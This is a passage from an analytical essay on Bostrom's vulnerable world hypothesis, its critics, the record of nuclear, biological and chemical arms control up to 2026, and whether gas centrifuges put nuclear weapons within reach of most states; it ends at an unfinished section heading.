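A weapon that kills more people per attack can be harder to use and still cause 1.2 billion deaths, because fewer attacks are needed. It would take 12,000 attacks that kill 100,000 people each, 120 that kill ten million each, or one that kills 1.2 billion. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any threat of punishment. That would be at least 8,000 people today. If 8,000 people made one attack each, each attack would have to kill 150,000 people to reach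 the same total. Thermonuclear bombs in large cities would kill that many, but bombs like the one dropped on Hiroshima might not. The attacks could still reach the economic threshold sooner if people abandoned the cities.

The figure of one in a million is a guess. Bostrom supports it by arguing that people vary so much that some fraction will choose any given action, however immoral or self-defeating. He points to hackers who have disabled city services for ransom, but accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon.

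The label "apocalyptic residual" also covers people with very different aims. Someone who destroys a city for revenge or in a failed extortion plot may not want civilization to end. In the easy-nukes story, civilization ends because many such people act separately. Bio-doom requires only one team, but its members must be willing to kill billions, probably including their own families, and to work together for a year without anyone backing out or talking. The world surely contains more potential city-destroyers than potential destroyers of humanity, so evidence about one group is a poor guide to the size of the other.

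Bostrom argues that shrinking the residual would help less than one might expect. Halving it prevents devastation only if the number of attackers needed lies between the new size and the old one. Nobody knows that number in advance, and he suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. For example, a new technology might let one person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone. Halving the residual shrinks it by 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans four orders, halving prevents devastation in about 7.5 percent of cases, in line with his own figure of 5 or 10 percent.

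This calculation applies if everyone in the residual who can attack does so. If attempts are rare and usually fail, halving the number of willing people roughly halves the hazard rate, so demand-side measures help much more than Bostrom's figure suggests.

Weapons can also stay in the hands of states and still devastate civilization, if states acquire stronger reasons to use them. Bostrom calls this a Type-2a vulnerability, and his example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could expect to strike back after a surprise attack, largely because neither could find all the other's missile submarines. Suppose that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived more or less unharmed, or believed that it would, and each would have had reason to attack out of fear that the other was about to. This requires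 no apocalyptic residual, only ordinary leaders in a bad position. (Bostrom's typology also includes Type-2b, in which a great many people each do a little damage, as with a much worse version of global warming, and Type-0, in which a technology has a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident.)

### How a vulnerability closes

A vulnerability begins when somebody discovers the dangerous technology. It ends when protection becomes good and cheap enough to keep the damage tolerable, or when society loses the ability to make the weapon. Losing the ability may not be enough, since finished bombs could outlast the factories. If no protection is possible and technology does not regress, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Bostrom suspects that no protection against nuclear weapons may be possible.

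A society can also survive with the vulnerability still present if it changes the default condition enough to prevent an attack. Bostrom calls this stabilization, and he concludes that in the Type-1 cases it would require surveillance and stronger global governance.

The order of inventions therefore matters even if people eventually invent everything. A vaccine developed before the corresponding weapon may prevent the vulnerability altogether. Bostrom's principle of "differential technological development" calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for the added risk.

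### Recipes for ruin

Easy nukes would require different laws of physics, so a sceptic can say that they show nothing about the real world. Nielsen tries to meet this objection with the example of a planet that obeys the actual laws of chemistry. He is looking for what he calls "recipes for ruin", simple instructions for immense destruction that are cheap to follow and close to impossible to govern.

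Nielsen's planet is covered in magnesium sand and has a carbon dioxide atmosphere. A thin coat of inert magnesium oxide protects each grain. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and take its oxygen. Somebody who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that spread across the sands, consuming everything in its path. Until then, the idea of such a fire would seem absurd. Nielsen says he has done only basic checks on the chemistry, not the detailed calculations.

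One might object that lightning or a meteorite would have lit the sand long ago. People make the same argument about Earth, that an easy catastrophe would already have happened by chance. Nielsen answers that chance events cover only a tiny part of what is possible, while someone who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous arrangement. This is a good answer for intricate devices, but a weaker one for his imagined planet, where the trigger is little more than a spark. Even if the chemistry works, the example shows only that a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it, and nobody knows how often that happens.

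Nielsen's alternative is the Friendly World Hypothesis, one version of which is that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even under the semi-anarchic default condition. He believed something like this for most of his life, and he thinks many technology enthusiasts consider it too obvious to defend. He now takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive basic research should continue forever.

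As Nielsen acknowledges, the two hypotheses are not opposites. There is a range of positions between them, and both can be true. For example, a future technology might, by default, be almost certain to kill two billion people but leave the rest able to rebuild. A world with that technology would be vulnerable by Bostrom's threshold but could still be friendly in Nielsen's sense, because civilization would survive. Two people can therefore argue about whether the world is "vulnerable" when they disagree only about how bad a disaster has to be to count.

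### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson, who admires Bostrom, doubts that technology is letting ever smaller groups do more damage, a trend many readers take Bostrom's paper to describe. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Hanson 2018), he notes that people often warn of this trend in guns, germs, hacking and other means, but says he had yet to see a data series showing it for any of them.

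Hanson also cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He cites the researcher Anders Sandberg as well, who plotted an index of weapons' lethality in 2018 and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But the heavier weapons need large support teams, and the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

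The best reply is that Bostrom's hypothesis does not need a trend, because one discovery could put mass destruction within many people's reach almost overnight. Bostrom imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining the following week how anybody could use it to kill on a huge scale. Nobody could have foreseen this from a flat trend up to that point. Records of damage also depend partly on what people chose to do, so they may miss a growing capability that nobody has used yet.

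This reply saves the hypothesis, but if the danger arrives in a sudden jump, believers cannot cite a steady rise in destructive power as evidence for it. The reply does not work for the argument from ever-cheaper technology, which requires the number of actors capable of mass destruction to grow. Hanson's request for data is reasonable when applied to that argument.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". For every extreme and unlikely scenario in which stronger government saves the world, someone can imagine another in which it ruins the world, and weighing them is very hard. Bostrom's answer is that the hypothesis is one consideration in favour of stronger government, and he leaves the overall balance open. He says little about the dangers of stronger government because he regards them as well known, but Hanson thinks that anyone who looks for new benefits of government should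 look just as hard for new harms.

### Problems with the urn

The urn makes the hypothesis easy to remember, and *How vulnerable is the world?*, a version for general readers by Bostrom and van der Merwe, opens with it. But the urn also makes the conclusion look more secure than it is, because a single black ball in the urn guarantees disaster eventually if the balls never change colour and people keep drawing.

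The physicist David Deutsch rejects that picture. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Walker, he says that every white ball reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge makes people more resilient, even to dangers they have not yet discovered. He also says that many past civilizations fell because they lacked a little more knowledge, such as how to manage hygiene or irrigation, and that none fell from having too much science. A few people may work on destroying civilization, but far more can work on countermeasures.

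Bostrom can accept much of this. He concedes that the simple urn is unrealistic and suggests adding features such as balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour and elastic bands that pull several out together. His account of how vulnerabilities close already implies that one invention can make another safe. He also agrees that no civilization seems to have destroyed itself with its inventions, apart from possible local cases such as deforestation on Easter Island. Deutsch takes this record as evidence that knowledge protects people, while Bostrom attributes it to luck. The record is not enough to show who is right, because no earlier civilization had the tools that worry Bostrom.

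The number of defenders is less reassuring than Deutsch suggests. A thousand researchers working on a vaccine do not help if the disease spreads before they finish. Having more defenders helps most when they have time, or when a defence works against attacks nobody has yet thought of.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay written for a criticism contest, extends Deutsch's argument. It assumes that every dangerous technology has at least one "antidote". For an engineered disease, this might be better vaccines or protective equipment. If so, discovering many technologies at once makes it more likely that the antidote arrives by the time the danger does, and faster progress shortens any gap between them. On this view, slowing technology down could increase the risk.

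Whether faster research would prevent a disaster depends on how long an antidote takes to reach people. Suppose the antidote comes ten years after the weapon and takes another ten years to reach everyone, with a hazard rate of 0.05 a year throughout those 20 years. The chance of disaster is 63 percent. If research runs twice as fast, the exposure falls to 15 years and the chance of disaster falls to 53 percent. The chance falls to 39 percent only if production and distribution also take half the time. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people.

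The assumption that every danger has an antidote is harder to defend. The essay bases it on the claim that harmless inventions must vastly outnumber dangerous ones, but no number of harmless inventions guarantees that one of them will stop a nuclear explosion. If some weapon has no antidote, faster progress just means we invent it sooner.

### What could count as evidence

Nielsen does not think anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent. Even a cheap device that wiped out humanity would refute only the Friendly World Hypothesis, without showing that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

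The safe record so far is only weak evidence that future inventions will be safe. Suppose, as in the simple urn, that draws are independent and that every possible share of black balls was equally likely at the start. After n safe draws, the chance that the next n are also safe is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. Centuries of safe invention are therefore compatible with an even chance of disaster over the next equal number of inventions, which might take only decades. The true odds could be better, because some inventions can protect against others, or worse, because recent inventions are more powerful than old ones.

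Extinction would also leave nobody to record the failure. This matters less for Bostrom's threshold, because up to 85 percent of people could survive an event that meets it, and historians would know if one had happened.

The word "sufficiently" causes more trouble. If civilization survives a dangerous technology by tightening its controls, a believer can say that civilization had sufficiently left the default condition, so survival never counts against the hypothesis. To prevent this, believers would have to say beforehand how much control counts as leaving. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, is a useful benchmark. States solved a serious global problem without a world government or mass surveillance, so a danger that a similar treaty can control is not a black ball.

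Evidence about particular technologies is more informative than any count of past inventions. The hypothesis would gain support if people of ordinary skill could complete the hardest step towards a contagious weapon with common equipment, and no affordable defence existed. It would lose support if that step stayed hard for decades while the other steps got cheaper. It would also lose support if cheap air filters and protective equipment could stop most airborne diseases, including new ones, because that would remove one of the most likely candidates for a black ball.

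## How well arms control has worked since 1945

The premise that controls cannot keep up with technology can be tested against a longer record than the argument's other premises. Governments have negotiated over weapons of mass destruction since 1946, and most new controls followed an event that exposed a gap in the old ones.

### From owning the atom to sharing it

The earliest plan was also the most ambitious. In March 1946 advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from diverting civil nuclear plants to weapons. They proposed that an international authority own or run every dangerous part of the industry, from uranium mines to the plants that produce fissile material. Any country that built such a plant for itself would be in violation, so nobody would have to work out what the plant was for.

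The financier Bernard Baruch took a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy the bombs first and refused to give up its veto. Either order would have left one side exposed in the meantime. The talks had stalled by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

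In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a programme under which the United States would help other countries with civil nuclear technology if they promised to use it peacefully. The programme led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and it spread research reactors and training to dozens of countries. India's case showed that such promises could not be relied on without inspections. Canada supplied India with a reactor and the United States supplied the heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, which it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

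### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, is still the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members give up the right to nuclear weapons and in return may use civil nuclear technology under IAEA inspection.

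These inspections, known as safeguards, work much like a financial audit. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh it, take samples, fit seals and cameras, and check the results against the government's records. The inspectors have no power to stop anyone from taking material, but they aim to notice that it is missing early enough for other governments to react.

India's 1974 nuclear test did not violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had never joined, but it showed that a country outside the treaty could buy what it needed from members. In 1975 the main exporters began meeting to agree on common rules, so that no seller could win business by setting looser conditions. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group did not require buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities until 1992. In 2008 it exempted India from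 this requirement at the urging of the United States, which wanted India as a partner.

Iraq exposed a worse gap. It was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had passed its inspections, but these checked only the material it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a research centre that the IAEA had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and test dust for traces of nuclear work. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but it is voluntary. Iran, which had been applying it without ratifying it, stopped in 2021.

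Inspectors caught North Korea's violation in 1992, when their samples did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. A decade of bargaining followed, including a 1994 deal that froze the plutonium programme for eight years. When that deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which members may do at three months' notice, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. Better inspections would not have helped, because other governments already knew what was happening but could not agree on a response that would stop it and that they were willing to carry out.

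### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it from the start. Fidler (2004), in *International Law and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, points out that the two superpowers drew opposite conclusions about the value of biological weapons in the early 1970s. The United States ended its offensive programme while the Soviet Union accelerated its own. Much of the Soviet work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on contagious diseases, including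 smallpox.

Outsiders had one strong clue that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, an anthrax accident in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and no foreign inspector had the right to check. Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from two senior scientists who defected, in 1989 and 1992. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

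The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme for some 20 years under a treaty that forbade it. This is the clearest failure in the history of arms control, and it involved the kind of weapon that could plausibly do the most damage. But the Soviet Union was a superpower with closed cities and a huge budget, so the case is weak evidence about whether a small group could hide as well.

Negotiators spent the rest of the 1990s drafting a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and biodefence secrets. The convention has nearly 190 members, but its permanent support office has only a few staff.

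### Chemical weapons and the limits of a declaration

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession, and Iraq used them on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans possession too. Under it, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has a staff of about 500, watch the destruction of stockpiles and visit chemical factories.

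Eight countries declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention, totaling about 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of these declared weapons in July 2023. No other treaty has eliminated so much of a class of weapons under inspection. States were probably more willing to give up chemical weapons because they had limited military value, since soldiers with masks and suits can survive them.

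Syria showed the weakness of relying on countries to declare their own chemical weapons. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American count. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine in several attacks. Syria had either hidden some sarin or made more. Chlorine is even harder to control, because countries need it to purify water and a treaty could not ban it entirely.

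The inspectors and investigators did their job in Syria, as they had in North Korea. But in November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint investigation that had blamed Syria, its ally. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a small punishment for gassing civilians. Still, Syria lost most of its stockpile during a civil war. Without the convention, those 1,300 tonnes might have been available to the government or to whoever captured them.

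### Why some technologies are easier to control by agreement

Two properties of a technology explain much of why some arms control treaties have inspectors and others do not: how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use it. Dual use alone cannot explain the difference, because nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology.

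If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, other countries need close inspections to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, close inspections reveal much more than the weapon, such as the weak points of other military equipment or the trade secrets of whole industries. An agreement is hardest to reach when both are true, because the inspections governments need would reveal too much for them to allow.

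| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships: treaties in 1922 and 1930, without inspectors |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of fissile material: treaty with close inspections | Satellites since about 1970, modern biotechnology, cyber weapons: no limits, or none that anyone can verify |

Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. A few years later, missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites, so each side could tell them apart by satellite.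 In the arms talks of the 1970s the United States no longer asked for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

In the 1960s satellites did only a few jobs, and military ones were fairly easy to recognize. By the late 1970s armies and businesses depended on them, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. The Soviets wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon. The Americans said it was not one but struggled to find a way to prove it.

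Civil and military uranium enrichment look alike from outside, but enrichment has few other uses, and inspecting all of it reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear technology. They accepted inspections anyway, partly because the Soviet Union would have less reason to fear a secret German bomb, and so less reason to attack.

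Biological weapons are hard to control through inspections because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and medicine, farming and industry all rely on the same methods. In 2001 the United States predictably objected to proposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which would have been too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for honest companies. Chemical technology is just as common in industry, but governments could accept inspections because chemical weapons have only a narrow military role. Chemical companies pressed for rules to protect their secrets.

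As a technology becomes cheaper and gains more uses, it tends to move towards the bottom-right cell, where agreements are hardest. This supports the claim that controls weaken as general-purpose technologies spread. When governments cannot control a technology, they can still ban its use in attacks, as the Geneva Protocol did, because an attack is easier to observe than a capability. However, they can then respond only after people have been hurt.

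The scheme fits the past well, perhaps because the scholars who sorted technologies into its categories already knew how the negotiations had ended. It also leaves out politics. The Soviet Union had resisted inspections of almost anything on its territory since 1946, so a biological treaty with inspectors was unlikely in 1972 whatever the state of biology. Missiles are in the category that should be easiest to control, yet no treaty has limited them since February 2026.

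### What people expected

In 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow made the argument from accumulated risk. He told an audience of American scientists that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some of them were statistically certain to explode within ten years. No nuclear weapon has exploded in an attack since then.

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had them. By the end of 1975, at most seven did, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, and India, which had tested a device but not yet built a usable arsenal. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

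Kennedy was describing what would happen if his efforts failed, so the outcome does not strictly prove him wrong. Forecasters of the time were mostly right that many industrial countries would soon be able to build a bomb, but wrong about how many would do it. By common counts, around 30 states have at some point explored nuclear weapons and ten have built them, of which only South Africa has given them up.

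| State | What it had | When it stopped | What seems to have mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Advanced research towards a bomb | around 1970 | Cost, and doubt that a small arsenal would make it safer |
| South Korea | An early secret programme | mid-1970s | American threats to withdraw support |
| Taiwan | A secret programme, stopped and revived | 1988 | American pressure, after a scientist informed on it |
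| Argentina and Brazil | Rival enrichment programmes | by 1991 | Civilian governments, and inspections of each other |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs | 1989–1991 | The end of nearby wars and of white minority rule |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Soviet weapons left on their soil | by 1996 | Money, pressure and security assurances; Moscow kept the launch codes |
| Libya | Equipment bought from the A. Q. Khan smuggling network | 2003 | Sanctions, and the interception of a shipment |

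South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It built them in secret from the late 1970s, outside the NPT, and export restrictions failed to stop it. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola and as the Soviet threat was fading. His government may also not have wanted to hand the bombs to its successor. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 but did not reveal that it had built bombs until 1993. Inspectors then checked its production records to confirm that no material was missing.

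South Africa's decision to disarm shows that a government can lose interest in nuclear weapons even after paying for them, but not that other governments would do the same. A government considering disarmament today has less encouraging examples than South Africa had. Ukraine gave up the weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia and other countries, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons program, and in 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew him.

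### Arms control in 2026

Fidler argued in 2004 that arms control treaties were ceasing to be the main response to these weapons. He expected the treaties to survive, but thought governments would rely on them less and turn to other means, including force. For about a decade his forecast looked premature. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set detailed limits on its programme, and the destruction of chemical stockpiles continued to completion. The events of 2026 fit his forecast much better.

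New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*, Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year and says it got no answer. The Trump administration wants any new treaty to include China, which refuses because its arsenal is much smaller.

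The expiry of New START changed less than it might seem, because inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. It also doesn't give any new country nuclear weapons. But the NPT's non-nuclear members gave up such weapons partly in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and they can now say that promise has been broken. In November the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no timetable for the dialogue and no plans for arms control talks.

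The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. One important reason, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), was a dispute over a sentence saying that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. Negotiators had already weakened the draft to attract support. They had removed any expression of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme and a direct call for talks to replace New START, according to the Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*.

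The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the three conferences broke down over a single regional issue. He thinks reviews should not focus on such issues, even if they cannot ignore them. The NPT remains in force even when its members cannot agree on a document. Whether members leave is a better test of the treaty's health, and so far only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

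Iran might be the next country to build nuclear weapons. The 2015 deal capped its uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, but the United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran then went far beyond the limit. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News. A bomb needs roughly 90 percent. By the IAEA's yardstick, that stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

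On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined the campaign before it ended 12 days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well. Iran had declared another plant in 2025, at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen (Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in late February 2026. The heaviest fighting had died down by April, without a settlement.

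Inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports. That is why the IAEA can put the missing stockpile at exactly 440.9 kg. For more than a year, it has been unable to verify the location or condition of that uranium, or of about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium. Iran has let inspectors into its Bushehr power station but not into the bombed sites. In November the agency wrote that it could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material.

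On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first referral in 20 years. After the 2006 referral, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not. This time the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China voted against the referral and both have vetoes. Iran says it would accept inspections as part of a wider settlement. In late November its nuclear chief said the agency could not demand access while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

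It is unclear whether the strikes left Iran further from a bomb. They destroyed equipment that would take time to replace, but they also ended the inspections that would have shown what Iran did next. They may also have made a bomb more attractive, since the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which had none, while nobody has attacked North Korea since it got one. However, inspectors had known for four years that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, and this had not stopped it.

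### Controls, low demand or luck

Six countries built nuclear weapons in the 25 years before the NPT came into force, and four have done so in the 56 years since, so the rate fell from about one every four years to one every 14. No country except North Korea has joined the treaty and then built a bomb. These figures somewhat overstate the treaty's effect, because the richest and most motivated countries had already built bombs by 1970, and several that wanted one did not join.

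Controls on their own have rarely stopped a determined and capable government from building nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all built them despite the controls. Iraq, Libya and Syria did not, but Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and defeat in war ended Iraq's programme in 1991. Controls have made the work slower, more expensive and easier to detect, which matters because governments change their minds. Argentina, Brazil and Libya all spent years on programmes that they gave up before they had a weapon.

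Low demand has done more than restricted supply to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Most countries have never tried to get the bomb, and some that easily could, such as Germany and Japan, have chosen not to. But demand is low partly because of controls and alliances. Inspections let Argentina and Brazil stop worrying about each other, and an American promise of protection reassures Japan. Separating supply from demand is therefore somewhat artificial, and countries may start to want the bomb if these controls and alliances weaken. Caves and Carus observed that some American allies were already having doubts about American protection.

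Luck is harder to rule out. If each of the 30 states that explored nuclear weapons had an independent two in three chance of building them, the expected number of nuclear states would be 20, and the chance of ten or fewer would be about one in 5,000. But the decisions were not independent, since China's bomb encouraged India's, and India's encouraged Pakistan's. If a West German bomb in the 1960s would have set off a wave of others, and West Germany had a two in three chance of building one, then the world had a one in three chance of avoiding that wave and may simply have been lucky. Luck probably played a larger part in preventing nuclear war than in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer talked him out of it.

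Low demand seems to have done most to keep the number of nuclear states small, while controls gave demand time to fall. The number of nuclear powers has not grown as fast as states' ability to build the weapons, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument that containment must fail. It is weak evidence about small groups, because a cult has no allies to reassure it, no trade to lose through sanctions and no declared stockpile to inspect.

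## Whether the gas centrifuge put the bomb within reach of most states

Many more states could probably build nuclear weapons than have done so, in large part because of the gas centrifuge. The centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards, leaving a higher proportion of uranium-235 near the middle. Its history is the best-documented test of the idea that general technological progress lowers the cost of making weapons of mass destruction.

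### A smaller plant

During the Second World War, the United States built a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion. At its peak it employed 12,000 people, covered 44 acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes this comparison from Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

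The comparison is somewhat unfair because Oak Ridge was the first plant of its kind and was built in a hurry during the war. The $20 million also covers only enrichment, and a country still needs uranium, a working weapon and a way to deliver it. But even $200 million is a small sum for most governments.

Most of the fall in scale came from one invention, the gas centrifuge. General progress mattered afterwards, as ordinary industry caught up with a machine that stayed much the same. Nextgov's *Expert* quotes Kemp as saying that the technologies needed for nuclear weapons "have remained static", while states' own capabilities have grown steadily for half a century.

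American officials foresaw the risk that gas centrifuges would help more countries build nuclear weapons. *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk* (National Security Archive, 2012) reproduces once-secret studies from the early 1960s. In one, the contractor Union Carbide estimated how many years different kinds of country would need to produce weapons material with centrifuges, and it revised the estimates four years later.

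| Kind of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964 estimate, with some knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Some industry | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Little industry | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with an industrial country's help | Not possible alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

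The contractor's estimates grew longer, evidently because it had come to think the job was harder. Yet its team of no more than 15 people took only 15 months to learn to make centrifuges and run a group of them together. An official at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, wrote in 1960 that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop the technology.

### Kemp's case for turning to motives

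Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined whether these fears had come true. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes in 20 countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen of them, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that technology had once been a real barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. By his count, 14 countries succeeded with few people and little equipment, using resources that many or most developing countries could now match. In his summary of the study, the former British diplomat Jenkins says 13 countries succeeded without outside help.

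Kemp argues that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could deny them. A secret plant would also be very hard to find, because it is small and uses little power. Iran's programme stayed largely secret until 2002, even though it depended on foreign suppliers. Nobody can tell from the record how often detection fails, because any programme that nobody has found would be missing from it.

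If states can no longer be kept from the technology, containment depends on whether they want the bomb. In MIT News' *3 Questions* interview, Kemp gives his reasons why most countries capable of building one have not. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but never built nuclear weapons. Many such countries seem content to know that they could build a bomb if they needed one, and building it would lose them valuable trade and alliances. Kemp wants governments to reduce the threats that make other states feel they need a bomb, and to ostracize leaders who seek one for prestige. He cites the stigma against chemical weapons as a precedent, though it did not stop Syria from using them.

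Kemp would keep export controls. They can force a country to develop its own machines and solve the technical problems itself, which takes time, and they can keep the best centrifuges out of reach. They also help to block other routes to a bomb. But he argues that governments rely on them to stop competent, determined states, which they can no longer do.

The survey is stronger evidence about countries like Italy than about nearly all states. Countries that tried to build centrifuges were probably better equipped than those that never tried, so 14 successes out of about 20 do not give the success rate for the rest of the world. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation in the US Energy Department's archive, is less alarming about the states that caused most concern. It says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and turned to illicit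 or questionable purchases abroad. Kemp could answer that they bought parts because it looked quicker, not because they had no choice. The purchases alone do not show which explanation is right.

### Montgomery's four stages

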